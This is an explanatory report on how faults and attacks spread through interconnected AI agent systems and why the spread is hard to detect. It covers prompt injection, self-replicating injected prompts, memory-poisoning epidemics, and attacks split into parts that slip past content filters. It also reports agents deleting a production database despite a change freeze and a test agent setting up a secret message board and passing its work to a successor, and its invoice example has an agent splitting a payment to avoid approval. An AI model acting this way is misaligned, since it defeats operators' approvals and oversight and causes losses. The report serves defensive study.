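# Detecting and containing harmful behaviour in interconnected AI agent systems

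## What an interconnected agent system is and how it can fail

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop, in which the model plans a step, acts through a tool, observes the result and plans again. A multi-agent system consists of two or more agents whose outputs can affect one another. The operator is the organisation that runs the system and is responsible for what it does. Companies already use agents to process documents, answer customers and write code, and some let agents hand work to other agents. Unlike with a single agent, harm in a multi-agent system can start in one part and surface in another, after passing through parts that did exactly what their designers intended.

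Interconnected agent systems are less common than discussion of them suggests. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) consulted online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups for *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government. In mid-2026, they found that organisations had many agents but seldom connected them on purpose. Coding was the main exception, because commercial coding tools start worker agents to handle parts of a task in parallel. But agents working for different employees can also interact by accident when they use the same documents, calendars or codebases, so an operator may be running a multi-agent system without having decided to build one.

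### How agents work and connect

Suppose a firm uses five AI agents to pay its suppliers. An intake agent reads incoming email. A records agent keeps supplier details, including bank accounts, in a shared database. A checking agent compares each invoice with those details, a payment agent sends the money, and a supervising agent assigns the work and tracks its progress. This example is invented, unlike the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets, but it is small enough to follow step by step.

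Suppose an invoice arrives without an order number. A conventional program would probably reject it. The intake agent can plan how to find the missing number, search the mailbox, observe that an earlier message contains it, and continue. Reid and colleagues consider this loop of planning, acting and observing to be what makes something an agent, because it lets the system try another route when the first one fails. They caution that an agent "plans" only in the sense that it produces outputs we would call planning if a person had produced them, which implies nothing about what happens inside it.

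Tools are the functions that the surrounding software lets the model call, such as a mailbox search or a bank transfer. If the payment agent writes "pay this invoice", no money moves until it calls the bank's payment tool. Tools also return text to the agent, so a tool can itself do harm. Microsoft (2026), in an update to its taxonomy of agent failures, lists poisoned tool descriptions and malicious tool servers that override the behaviour of trusted ones. Because agents are not the only source of harm, this report uses "component" for any part of the system that can pass harm on, whether an agent, a tool, a memory store or a shared service.

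Agents connect most visibly through messages, and a message can be accurate and still mislead. Reid and colleagues give the example of a contractor who asks a company chatbot for a flight to Sydney for a conference. The chatbot sends a booking agent an accurate plain-text summary, but it doesn't specify a departure city or cabin class. The booking agent makes its usual assumption that the traveller is an executive leaving from head office, and buys a business-class ticket departing from the wrong airport.

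Shared state is the memory, files, records and plans that several agents read and write. It can influence agents long after the exchange that produced it has ended. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026), which covers attacks on agents built with the open-source OpenClaw framework, describes an incident that began with a governance document that outsiders could edit. The corrupted document led an agent to try to shut down its peers, to remove users and to spread the altered policies to other agents.

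In delegation, one agent gives another a task and the permission to carry it out. When the supervising agent tells the payment agent to settle an invoice, it also lets that agent use the firm's bank account. Reid and colleagues observe that receiving agents tend to assume that someone upstream has approved the request.

These links make the five agents one system, however many language models they run on. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 197 works on multi-agent security, requires such a system to have at least two separately addressable participants that can affect one another through messages, shared state, delegated actions or collective decisions such as votes. The five agents would qualify even if they all ran on the same model, but a planner and a critic running inside a single agent would not.

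### Where the harm begins

A harmful component is one whose outputs or actions cause damage. A component can become harmful in at least three ways, any of which could happen at the invoice firm.

One way these systems can fail is through attack. The best-known technique is prompt injection, in which an attacker puts text in material an agent reads and the agent follows it as an instruction. In June 2025 researchers showed, in a case known as EchoLeak, that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot send out data without the user clicking on the malicious content. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 487 public disclosures, classifies EchoLeak as a demonstrated capability because nobody documented harm to a customer. A forged email that states a falsehood, such as a wrong account number, may work just as well as one that contains instructions.

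An honest error here is one that an agent makes while keeping to its task and without being attacked, whether or not the agent is sincere. For example, the intake agent may misread one digit of a genuine account number. *Cascading Failures in Agentic AI* (Henderson and Nagpal, 2025) gives a costlier example, in which a planning agent hallucinates that the finance department has approved mass refunds and a second agent processes thousands of them.

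The remaining origin is a legitimate task that an agent pursues by unacceptable means. Suppose the payment agent must clear every invoice by Friday, and a manager has to approve any payment above €10,000. The agent splits a bill for €18,000 into two payments of €9,000. The supplier is real and the total is right, but the agent has avoided the required approval. Something similar may have happened in July 2025 on the coding platform Replit, where a coding agent reportedly deleted a live production database despite a freeze on changes and repeated instructions not to make any. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) cites the case under "rogue agents". The case may not fit that category cleanly, because an agent that breaks a freeze may have lost track of the instruction or overridden it, and the two can look the same from outside.

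Kumar and colleagues count 110 attacks or attempted attacks in the wild, 92 of which did real harm, and 92 failures with no adversary, 87 of which did real harm. The counts include only incidents that people chose to disclose, so they can't be used to calculate failure rates, and the team's employer sells agent-security products. Still, they show that failures without an attacker deserve more than a brief mention. Testing does not always cover such failures. When Kumar and colleagues examined InjecAgent, a widely known benchmark, they found an attacker's instruction in all 1,054 cases.

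Other classifications sort failures by the damage they do. Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025) separates security failures, which compromise a system's confidentiality, availability or integrity, from safety failures, which often harm users or society. This division is useful, but it doesn't separate failures by origin. For example, a misread digit and a forged email both leave a false account number in the database.

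### Harmful data flow

A data flow is harmful when information reaches a place it must not reach. Secret information can leave the firm, as when a stranger asks which account the firm has on file for a supplier and the intake agent tells them. Untrusted content can also enter and steer an action, as when a stranger's email determines where the firm sends its money.

*Towards Unifying Quantitative Security Benchmarking for Multi Agent Systems* (2025) describes a hypothetical system in which one agent has access to a database and another to email. A single injected command passing between them could both extract data from the database and send fraudulent messages. Similarly, in EchoLeak, hostile text entered a single assistant and private data could leave through it.

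Whether a flow of data into or out of the firm is harmful depends on more than the data itself. The supplier's account number has to reach the bank for the supplier to be paid, and the firm has to accept email from outsiders because invoices arrive that way. Reading the stranger's message is harmless, but there is a problem if that message alone determines a payment.

### Cascading failure

In a cascading failure, a fault in one component causes faults in others, so the total damage exceeds that of the first fault. The idea predates AI agents, and engineers have studied it extensively in power grids and networks of connected devices, as *Looking Forward* (2025) recounts in a discussion of agent reliability. *CSnake* (2025), a paper on detecting such failures in software, follows the traditional distinction between a fault, which is a cause such as a bug, and an error, which is the incorrect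 state that results. A wrong number in a supplier database is an error in this sense, and it can have no effect for weeks until an agent uses it.

For agents, the standard reference is entry ASI08, "Cascading Failures", in the Top 10 for Agentic Applications. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), best known for its lists of software security risks, published the list on 9 December 2025 and credits more than 100 experts and practitioners (OWASP, 2025). In their launch statement, Sotiropoulos and colleagues summarise the entry: "False signals cascaded through automated pipelines with escalating impact". SC Media's *OWASP guides defenders on the new risks posed by AI agents*, produced with OWASP, paraphrases the definition as an initial defect being amplified into system-wide impact. The article lists the symptoms as rapid propagation, spread from one customer's part of a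 service to another's, and feedback loops that repeatedly trigger the same unsafe action.

Snyk's *Cascading Failures*, a training lesson from a security company, distinguishes ASI08 by how a defect spreads, whether it started as a hallucination, a poisoned memory, a malicious prompt or a corrupted tool response. Other entries on the list cover particular origins, such as goal hijacking and memory poisoning, so a single incident often falls under several entries. In the catalogue by Kumar and colleagues, the 451 records within the list's scope have 964 codes in total.

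Definitions differ on how far a fault must travel. A September 2025 draft of the entry by Henderson and Nagpal describes an error that passes from one agent to another. Kumar and colleagues use a working rule that requires only that a fault propagate beyond its origin "across agents, sessions, workflows, or a fleet". Under that wording, a corrupted memory that spoils the same agent's work a week later would count.

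A failure can stay within one agent. Suppose the payment agent pays €1,900 instead of €190, and no other component uses the figure. The firm loses €1,710, but the error doesn't spread. Several agents may also fail independently, without one mistake causing another. For example, the intake agent might misread a date in the morning and the checking agent might overlook a duplicate invoice in the afternoon.

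Agents can also fail together because of a shared cause. If the firm runs ten copies of its checking agent and their common instructions contain a flaw, all ten may make the same mistake at once. This can look much like a cascade, but no fault has travelled between the copies, so cutting the links between them would not help. Reid and colleagues call these correlated failures and cite evidence that separately designed agents can have them too. In an evaluation by Kim and colleagues of more than 350 language models, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

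Yang and colleagues propose distinguishing these cases by removing the connection between agents and observing what happens to the failure. If it stays much the same, the system inherited it from an individual agent. If it shrinks, interaction amplified it, and if it disappears, it came from the combination. This test doesn't work for harms such as collusion, which exist only as a relation between agents and have to be studied with the connection in place. The test is often impractical on a live system, but when someone claims that a failure was a cascade, it is still right to ask what would have happened without the connection.

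A chain of systems can fail even when no part of it is broken in the ordinary sense, which makes "fault" an awkward word for such cases. SiliconANGLE (2026) describes an outage at the internet company Cloudflare in which a permissions change made a database query return duplicate results. The configuration system correctly turned these results into a valid but oversized file, which the next program correctly rejected for exceeding its size limit. These were conventional automated systems, but Yang and colleagues report a similar result for agents, in which truthful reports steer a group towards a false belief.

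### The forged email

Suppose the invoice firm now receives an email that appears to come from a regular supplier. The email gives new bank details for the supplier, but the account belongs to a fraudster. Attached is an invoice for a delivery the firm is expecting. The email contains false information but no hidden instructions.

| Step | What happens | What someone could have noticed |
|---|---|---|
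| Arrival | The intake agent reads the email. | The supplier did not send it. |
| Message | The intake agent tells the records agent that the supplier has a new account. | An outsider's claim has turned into a statement of fact. |
| Shared state | The records agent overwrites the old account number in the database. | A long-standing account has changed on the strength of one email. |
| Check | The checking agent compares the invoice with the database and finds that the account numbers agree. | Both numbers came from the same email. |
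| Payment | The payment agent sends the money, with permission from the supervising agent. | The firm has never paid this account before. |
| Supervision | The supervising agent receives a report of success for every task. | An account changed, and money went to it soon afterwards. |
| Aftermath | The real supplier asks why nobody has paid. | The firm's books show a completed payment. |

The failure starts with an attack, and the harm flows inward, from an untrusted email to a bank transfer. It becomes a cascade because the database now holds the fraudster's account number. The firm loses the first payment and will also lose the next one, even if the supplier's invoice is genuine. The checking agent performed its comparison correctly, but the check was worthless because the database no longer held the number's provenance, meaning the record of where it came from and what had happened to it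 since.

Suppose nobody notices anything until the supplier complains three weeks later. Those three weeks, from the first harmful act until the operator recognises it, are the detection delay. The firm can then suspend the payment agent to stop more money from leaving, which is containment. But the false account number is still in the database, along with any copies other agents have made, and the money already sent is still missing. Finding and repairing those effects is recovery, which suspending agents does not accomplish.

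## How one component's fault spreads to the others

At the invoice firm, the fraudster's account number reached the bank in stages. The intake agent passed it on in a message, and the records agent stored it in the database. The checking agent took the stored number as confirmation of the invoice, although both came from the same email, and the payment agent had permission to act on the result. Faults in other systems spread by the same four routes: messages, shared state, delegated permission and group decisions. Yang and colleagues treat each route as a separate point where an attack can cross from one agent to another.

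### Messages

An agent reads text from another agent together with its own instructions and writes something new, so its output is usually a paraphrase. The intake agent's paraphrase, for example, left out that the new account number came only from an email.

Paraphrase also makes a spreading fault hard to follow. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, count an agent as having adopted a false claim if its output states the claim or its conclusion depends on it. Under this definition, the payment agent adopted the fraudster's claim even if it never mentioned the supplier changing banks. A search of the logs for the original sentence would miss that adoption.

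An attacker can make a message spread from agent to agent by including an instruction to copy it. Lee and Tiwari (2024), in *Prompt Infection*, tested this on chains of agents in which the first read an outside document and the others refined the answer. They tried 360 combinations of user request and attack with GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo, both now old models. When each agent saw only part of the earlier conversation, an attack without the copying instruction often failed to get past the second agent. The copying version got further, though it succeeded about 20% less often than when all agents shared the full history. In these restricted chains, the spread ended if any one agent ignored the planted text.

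### Shared state

A fault can spread when one agent writes an entry to a memory, file or plan and another agent reads it later, often without knowing how it got there. The second agent then makes a decision that relies on the entry, and sometimes writes a further entry that repeats it. These entries remain after the original source is removed, so deleting the forged email, for instance, would not correct the firm's database.

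Summaries make it easier for one agent's mistake to spread to others. Asterisk's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* observes that agents often catch a mistake within a session by rereading their action logs. But after enough rounds of summarising, only the conclusion is left, and the next agent treats it as settled.

An example comes from AI Village, a public experiment in which several models, each with its own computer, pursue a common goal and talk in a group chat. In spring 2025, four of them were organising an event in San Francisco to celebrate a story they had written. According to AI Village's *The Story of the World's First AI-Organized Event*, OpenAI's o3 invented a mailing list of 93 people and told Claude Sonnet 3.7 to look it up. Sonnet took this as an instruction to create a file, and made an empty one, naming it as an export of 93 contacts.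 All four agents then spent four days trying to recover the list.

The agents ran for about two hours a day, so the four days amounted to roughly eight hours of work. They kept searching throughout, even though several people repeatedly told them that the file had never existed. Claude Opus 4 eventually tried to rebuild the list from its mailbox and ended up with the addresses of the agents themselves and the help desk. The empty file was probably a major reason the agents kept searching, because its name suggested that a real list had gone missing.

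AI Digest's timeline of the project, *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person*, includes an organiser's message about a similar false memory. The agents believed they had lost responses to their sign-up form. The organiser thought that one agent had hallucinated the responses and that all of them had then recorded the claim in memory. Nobody had attacked the system. Not everything spread between the agents, though. When Gemini 2.5 Pro emailed the others an image for the event, they ignored it. AI Village has no firm explanation for the difference.

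### Delegated permission

A fault can spread when one agent sends another a task, along with permission to use a tool or account. The receiving agent may check that the sender is entitled to ask, but it often lacks the information to check the reasons for the request. It then takes an action, such as a payment, a deletion or an email to a customer. This route does not always increase the number of affected agents, but it matters because it turns a wrong record into a loss, sometimes an irreversible one.

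Permissions that look harmless one at a time can also do harm in combination. In Lee and Tiwari's data-theft test, one agent could read outside documents, another could open a file of personal data, and a third could write and run code that contacted an outside server. None of them could have stolen the data alone, so reviewing each agent's permissions separately might have found nothing wrong. The need for coordination also made the attack harder. With more than three agents and a shared history, the self-copying attack did worse at this task than the simpler version, by 8.48% on average.

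The problem grows when an agent delegates a task outside its own company. Reid and colleagues warn that interactions between different organisations' agents can cause failures that no single organisation's controls can address.

### Group decisions

A vote, a judge or a summarising agent can combine several agents' answers into one decision. That decision appears to have the support of several agents, but it deserves more trust than a single agent's answer only if the agents reached their answers separately.

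Suppose five agents review an invoice, and each is wrong 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only about 6% of the time. If all five rely on the same database entry, and that entry is wrong 20% of the time, the vote will be unanimous but no more reliable than one agent. Real groups usually fall between these extremes, since even separately built models tend to share some errors.

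Xie and colleagues call a group of agents a "false consensus" when the share that has adopted an error passes a set threshold and stays there. They argue that such a group gets harder to correct over time because later plans and code build on the error. Their evidence is thin. When they intervened at steps 2, 4 and 6 of a workflow, the error had already affected 1.0, 2.9 and 3.9 rounds of work. An error that is corrected later will nearly always have affected more work, so these figures show that there is more to clean up rather than that the agents resist correction. The AI Village case is better evidence of resistance, although it is only one case.

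Groups of agents built on language models can also withstand some faulty members. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) compared them with groups of traditional agents on Byzantine fault tolerance, a group's ability to reach a sound decision when some members are faulty or dishonest. The language-model groups were more reliable across various network shapes.

### A simple model of spread

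How far a fault spreads depends on how many agents each affected agent reaches and how often they accept what they receive. Epidemiologists describe the spread of a disease with a number called R, the new cases that each case produces. For agents,

R = c × q

where c is the number of agents that an affected agent contacts and q is the chance that each of them accepts the content.

Suppose each affected agent contacts four others and half of them accept the content, so c is 4, q is 0.5 and R is 2. One agent affects two others, those two affect four, and after five rounds the total, including the first agent, is 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 63. If only one contact in five accepts the content, q is 0.2, R is 0.8 and each round affects fewer agents on average than the last. The expected total, again including the first agent, is then 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … = 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5. Both calculations assume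 that each agent passes the content on for only one round and that there are always enough unaffected agents to contact.

The model's most useful feature is the threshold at R = 1, below which a fault dies out. An operator can reduce R by cutting contacts or by making agents harder to convince. To keep R below 1, each agent must have fewer than two contacts if q is 0.5, and q must be below 0.25 if each agent has four contacts. Because R is an average, a fault can still die out when R is above 1. With four contacts and q at 0.5, R is 2, but all four of the first agent's contacts will reject the content one time in sixteen.

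The threshold is less informative for small systems. The invoice firm has only five agents, so even an R of 0.8 could be enough for a fault to affect most of them before it dies out. The model also treats all agents alike, but for the firm, it matters much more whether the false number reaches the payment agent than whether it reaches two agents or four. Some agents are also harder to convince than others. Microsoft Research found that a small fraction of agents with security-related habits limited how far attacks spread.

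The model also omits the effect of repetition. If four agents repeat a claim to another agent, and each has an independent 20% chance of convincing it, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%. In the model, each agent can pass the content on only once, whereas an agent with a false entry in its memory may pass that entry on for weeks.

In *Agent Smith*, Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) studied a fault that persists in agents' memory. They simulated up to one million agents built on LLaVA-1.5, a model that can read images, and put an image crafted to cause harmful behaviour into one agent's memory. In each round the agents chatted in random pairs, and the agent asking the questions shared an image from its memory with its partner. After 27 to 31 rounds, nearly all the agents carried the image and behaved harmfully.

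In the paper's mathematical model, an infected questioner infects its partner with chance β, and an infected agent recovers in each round with chance γ, for instance because the image drops out of its limited memory. The infection dies out if β ≤ 2γ. This is equivalent to the R threshold, because an infected agent asks the questions in half of the rounds and stays infected for 1/γ rounds on average, so early on it infects about β/(2γ) others. Above the threshold, having more agents offers little protection. If every contact succeeds and no agent recovers, infecting a billion agents takes only about 14 more rounds than infecting a million.

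These conditions favoured the attacker because all the agents ran the same model, so an image that worked on one was likely to work on the rest, and random pairing supplied new targets in every round.

Lee and Tiwari's results show that the spread of planted text depends heavily on whether it persists in agents' memories. They simulated towns of 10 to 50 agents that talked in random pairs and drew on three stored memories at a time. When the planted text also manipulated how agents rated the importance of their memories, it reached everyone in about 5 turns in a town of 10 and about 11 turns in a town of 50. Without that manipulation, the number of infected agents soon fell to zero.

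### A fuller model for fixed teams

The model in *From Spark to Fire* suits company systems better, because it follows a fixed team in which some agents read others' output and some do not. For each agent i, the model tracks s_i, the probability that the agent has adopted a particular false claim. From one round to the next, this becomes

s_i(t+1) = (1 − δ) s_i(t) + (1 − s_i(t)) × [1 − ∏ (1 − β s_j(t))]

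The first part covers the case in which agent i already holds the claim and keeps it, given that it drops the claim with probability δ in each round. The second part covers the case in which agent i does not yet hold the claim. The product runs over every agent j whose output agent i reads. Each of these agents that holds the claim makes one attempt per round to pass it on, which succeeds with probability β, and agent i adopts the claim if at least one attempt succeeds. Unlike R = c × q, this formula accounts for repetition, the limited number of agents and the layout of the team.

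While few agents are affected, the claim spreads if β × ρ(A) > δ. Here A is a table of which agents read which, and ρ(A) is its largest eigenvalue, which measures how strongly the network feeds content back into itself. The two models are closely related, with β corresponding to q. In a mesh, where every agent reads every other, ρ(A) equals the number of contacts c, so if agents always dropped a claim after one round (δ = 1), the condition would be R > 1.

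Xie and colleagues estimated these values by planting a meaningless codeword in teams of five agents and recording whose output contained it over five rounds, with 20 trials for each network shape. For the mesh, they estimated β at 0.37 and δ at 0.025. Each agent in the mesh had four contacts, so β × ρ(A) was 1.48, and the codeword would have spread even if each agent had repeated it only once. The agents hardly ever dropped it, and by the end it had reached 98% of them.

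The condition gives the wrong prediction for a one-way chain. No agent in a chain receives messages back from those it has influenced, so ρ(A) is zero and the formula predicts no growth, yet the codeword reached 92% coverage in the team's chain. The simpler model helps to explain why. With one contact per agent and β at 0.92, R is also 0.92, which is below the threshold, but the expected total is 12.5 agents and the chain had only five. A fault that would eventually die out can therefore still spread through the whole of a short chain.

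A codeword also shows only that agents copy text, not that they rely on a false claim. The model's typical error was 3 to 7 percentage points on the codeword data, but about 17 points on records of realistic attacks. Xie and colleagues describe their threshold as a heuristic for early analysis, not a calibrated predictor of risk, and that seems right.

The researchers also planted a more realistic error, an outdated notice about a data source that had moved, in teams of three or four agents built with six common frameworks. In five of the frameworks, every agent had adopted the error by the end, even though some teams included a reviewer. In the sixth, 89% of agents had adopted it. These results probably overstate how far an ordinary mistake would spread, because the researchers put the notice in the first agent's standing instructions, which models usually treat as authoritative.

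A separate test supports that suspicion. When Xie and colleagues inserted a bare false claim as an ordinary message, it corrupted the final result in almost none of the runs in most settings, although the rate reached 47% in one. When they presented the claim as company policy or an urgent security fix, it succeeded in 77% to 100% of runs in five of the six frameworks. An operator can't rely on a single measurement of q for an agent, because q also depends on how the content is worded.

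### The shape of the network

In a star-shaped team, where a central agent exchanges messages with workers that don't communicate with each other, how far an error spreads depends heavily on where it starts. When Xie and colleagues planted an error in the central agent of two such teams, it reached every agent in both. An error planted in a worker reached only 10% of the agents in one team and 16% in the other.

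Other comparisons of network shape are less clear. *NetSafe* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested teams of six GPT-4o-mini agents, one of which spread false answers. The table gives the accuracy of the other five, in per cent, before discussion and after ten rounds.

| Network shape | Checking facts | Common-sense questions | Maths problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 93.5 → 84.2 | 64.9 → 65.4 | 86.6 → 83.7 |
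| Ring | 93.9 → 78.2 | 63.9 → 61.4 | 87.1 → 83.9 |
| Binary tree | 93.9 → 75.0 | 63.2 → 57.5 | 87.6 → 83.0 |
| Star | 95.0 → 66.8 | 64.1 → 53.5 | 86.7 → 84.8 |
| Mesh | 94.1 → 80.4 | 63.6 → 58.3 | 87.1 → 85.8 |

On factual questions, the star lost 28 points and the chain only 9. Yu and colleagues conclude that highly connected systems are more vulnerable, but their results only partly support this. The mesh has the most connections, yet its final score on factual questions was higher than those of the ring, the tree and the star. It also had the highest final score on maths problems, though all five shapes ended within three points of one another. Perhaps agents can rework a disputed calculation but have no similar way to settle a disputed fact.

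Further studies don't rank network shapes consistently either. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2025), faulty agents reduced performance by 5.5% in a hierarchy, where one agent directs two others that also talk to each other, and by 10.5% and 23.7% in two other structures. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (2026) measured how often systems carried out harmful tasks, not how errors spread. On one benchmark, a mesh carried out harmful tasks less often than a single agent. On another, the single agent did so 4.5% of the time, compared with 9.1% for a star, 13.6% for a mesh and 15.9% for a chain. An operator can reasonably conclude that central agents need extra protection, but these studies don't identify a network shape that is safest for every task.

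### Whether the next agent repairs the fault

Agents sometimes correct what they receive. Researchers can study this by planting a fault and observing its effects, a method called fault injection. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) explains that many communication faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too dangerous to wait for in a live system.

*MAS-FIRE* (Jia, Deng and colleagues, 2026) injected 15 types of fault into three systems, running each with GPT-5 and with DeepSeek-V3. MetaGPT writes code in a fixed sequence of steps. Table-Critic answers questions about tables, and one of its agents judges the answers and can send faulty ones back for correction. Camel pairs two agents on a simulated shopping site. The researchers took the tasks that each system could normally solve and measured how many it still solved with a fault injected.

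With a corrupted plan, MetaGPT solved as few as 44% of those tasks, while Table-Critic solved more than 89%. With essential information removed, Camel solved about 67% and MetaGPT more than 90%. MetaGPT did better here because its agents keep messages in a shared pool, where later agents can find what is missing. Shared state can therefore help agents recover from a fault, although it can also preserve one. However, each system worked on its own kind of task, and like many multi-agent experiments, this one can't fully separate the effect of the design from other causes.

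The most damaging fault was an instruction to trust other agents without checking, which reduced MetaGPT's score to 0%. In Table-Critic, the researchers told the judge to accept every answer and then corrupted the answers. The system still solved 71% of its tasks with DeepSeek-V3 but only 6% with GPT-5, the stronger model, because GPT-5 usually obeyed the instruction, while DeepSeek-V3 often ignored it and checked anyway. When the fault in MetaGPT was a false statement instead of a bad instruction, GPT-5 scored 45% and DeepSeek-V3 scored 23%. A stronger model may therefore be better at noticing another agent's mistakes but also more likely to follow an instruction not to check for them.

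Duplicated, looping and misdirected messages did little harm in MetaGPT, the only system in which the researchers could test them. It still solved more than 93% of its tasks because conventional code filters out such messages before they reach a model. However, that code cannot detect a false account number.

Barrak (2025), in *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, studied errors that agents made by themselves. A planner proposed an answer, an executor worked on the problem after seeing that answer, and a critic reviewed the result. Barrak tested eight combinations of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 673 multiple-choice questions. On a set of exam questions, the planner was wrong 7% of the time when it ran on Gemini and 40% when it ran on GPT-4o. Barrak concludes that the planner's error rate is the strongest predictor of failure.

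Depending on the model and role, later agents in the study repaired an earlier error in 1% to 10% of cases and made a correct answer wrong in 0.25% to 1.9%. Barrak doesn't say whether these are percentages of all cases or only of those that contained an error. Other figures in the study suggest the former, which would mean that later agents repaired a larger share of the errors than these rates show. On the exam questions, GPT-4o as planner was wrong in 213 of 526 cases, but the pipelines it started produced only about 84 wrong final answers. Later agents must therefore have corrected at least 129 of the planner's errors, or about three in five.

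Accuracy also depended on how the agents handed over their work. Three Claude agents answered 61% of the programming questions correctly when each just passed its answer along, and 98% when they had defined roles and a structured handover. The structured pipelines cost two to three times as much as a single model and were considerably slower.

The executor and the critic could both see the original question, so they could work out the answer themselves and notice that the planner was wrong. The invoice firm's checking agent lacked this advantage. To catch the fraud, it would have needed information the forged email had not affected, such as the firm's earlier payments to that supplier.

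## Why failures are harder to notice when agents act independently

The invoice firm took three weeks to discover the fraud, and did so only because the real supplier complained. The email, the new account number and the payment had been in the firm's own systems throughout, but each looked like routine work, and no person or program compared them. Several features of agent systems make such delays more likely.

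### Harmless steps that do harm together

An attack can consist of parts that each look innocent. Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026), in *Conjunctive Prompt Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, built attacks from a trigger phrase in the user's request and a hidden template in one compromised agent. These caused harm only when the system's routing brought them together, and the attacks succeeded substantially more often when the researchers designed them around that routing. PromptGuard and Llama Guard, which screen text for attacks or unsafe content, did not reliably stop the attacks, and neither did restrictions on tools. A filter that judges one message at a time is unlikely to catch them, because neither part is suspicious on its own.

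Honest agents can also cause harm together. The invoice firm's payment agent might pay early to collect discounts, and its records agent might accept shorter payment terms because the firm always pays early. Both choices are reasonable, but together they could leave the firm short of cash, and an investigator would not find a single decisive mistake. Reid and colleagues call this diffuse causation.

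Tests of individual agents can easily miss these failures. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) write in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents." Harmful combinations often take several rounds of interaction to develop, so a test that grades each agent's answer to a single question would not reveal them. A monitor on the live system can also miss them, because it detects only what falls within its view. Yang and colleagues note that a monitor with a wider view can reconstruct more of an attack's path, but the operator must then trust it with more sensitive data and more control.

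### Errors that look like ordinary work

A conventional program often stops with an error message when it receives bad input, but a language model given a wrong account number will usually write a fluent sentence containing that number, with no sign that anything is wrong.

Programming is a partial exception, since faulty code often fails to run or fails a test. Reid and colleagues think this quick feedback is one reason agents do well at it. Legal work, by contrast, needs a qualified person to check it, and a long-term plan has no correct answer to compare it with. Companies most often connect agents on purpose for coding, so their experience so far may lead them to overestimate how quickly they would notice errors in other work.

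Agents also tend to check their own part of a job, while no agent compares the final result with what the user wanted. This is how the invoice firm's supervising agent could receive only reports of success.

Failures sometimes develop without an initial error. Agents that work together for a long time adapt to one another's use of words and files, and their shared conventions can drift away from the facts or the original task. For example, a group of agents might gradually come to treat "approved" as meaning that nobody had objected. Because the agents would all use the word the same way, a reviewer could detect the problem only by comparing their usage with the firm's approval rules, not by comparing the agents with one another.

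Memory adds a delay between the cause of a failure and its effect. If the supplier's next invoice had arrived a month after the forged email, a program that examined one day's activity at a time would have found a change of bank details on one day and an ordinary payment on another. By the time of the payment, the agent that accepted the email might no longer have been running. An operator tracing the missing money would have had to work back through a database lookup that was normal by itself.

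### More agents and longer runs

An operator may not know how many agents it is running. *Claude Code Swarms* (Osmani, 2026) describes a feature of Anthropic's coding tool that lets a lead agent delegate research, debugging and building to several teammates working in parallel. Each new agent has its own working context, so the reasons for a decision may be spread across several contexts. If the agents share one login, the records may not show which of them acted or on whose behalf. Reid and colleagues warn that if an operator stops the lead agent but not its workers, the workers can carry on unsupervised.

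Agents can also pass work to successors. Before the Hugging Face intrusion, an agent OpenAI was testing set up a secret message board. As its computing budget ran low, it handed its accumulated work to a new agent with more resources, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). Someone watching only the first agent would have seen its activity fade, even though the project continued.

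Yang and colleagues observe that many security experiments fix the agents and their connections for the whole run, whereas a deployed system may start agents, reroute messages and change permissions while it runs. For example, a finding that a group can tolerate one compromised agent in five offers little reassurance if a compromised agent can create more agents.

Agents can also do more work between one human instruction and the next. The usual measure is the time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines as the time humans typically take on tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for the evaluation organisation METR that the time horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months on tasks that mostly involve software. The time horizon was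 about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks.

The 27-hour figure measures human working time, and the agent may finish much sooner. An operator can therefore hand over more than three working days of work at once, though the agent fails about half the time on tasks of this length. If a person looks only at the result, the steps that led to it go unexamined. The trend is more certain than the individual figures. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's method in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% under every variation, while a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

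### Checkers that make the same mistakes

With so much work to check, an operator may give the checking to another model. How much this helps depends on whether the checker makes different mistakes from the worker. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models choose the same wrong answer, using two large collections of answers to multiple-choice questions. The 60% agreement rate given earlier comes from the smaller collection, which covered 71 models. Each question had three wrong options, so two wrong models picking at random would have agreed 33% of the time. In the larger collection, which covered 349 models and mostly offered ten options per question, wrong models agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

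Using a checker from a different company helps only a little. After allowing for other differences, sharing a developer raised agreement by about 2 percentage points in the first collection and 7 in the second. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even when they had different developers and designs. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

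The researchers also used strong models as judges, treating each judge's own answers as the answer key. The judges scored less accurate models too high, because they accepted any wrong answer they shared with those models, and scored more accurate models too low. A checker may therefore approve mistakes it shares with the worker, even when the checker is the stronger model, and a weaker checker may also reject correct work.

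Adding more checkers doesn't necessarily make failures easier to notice. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

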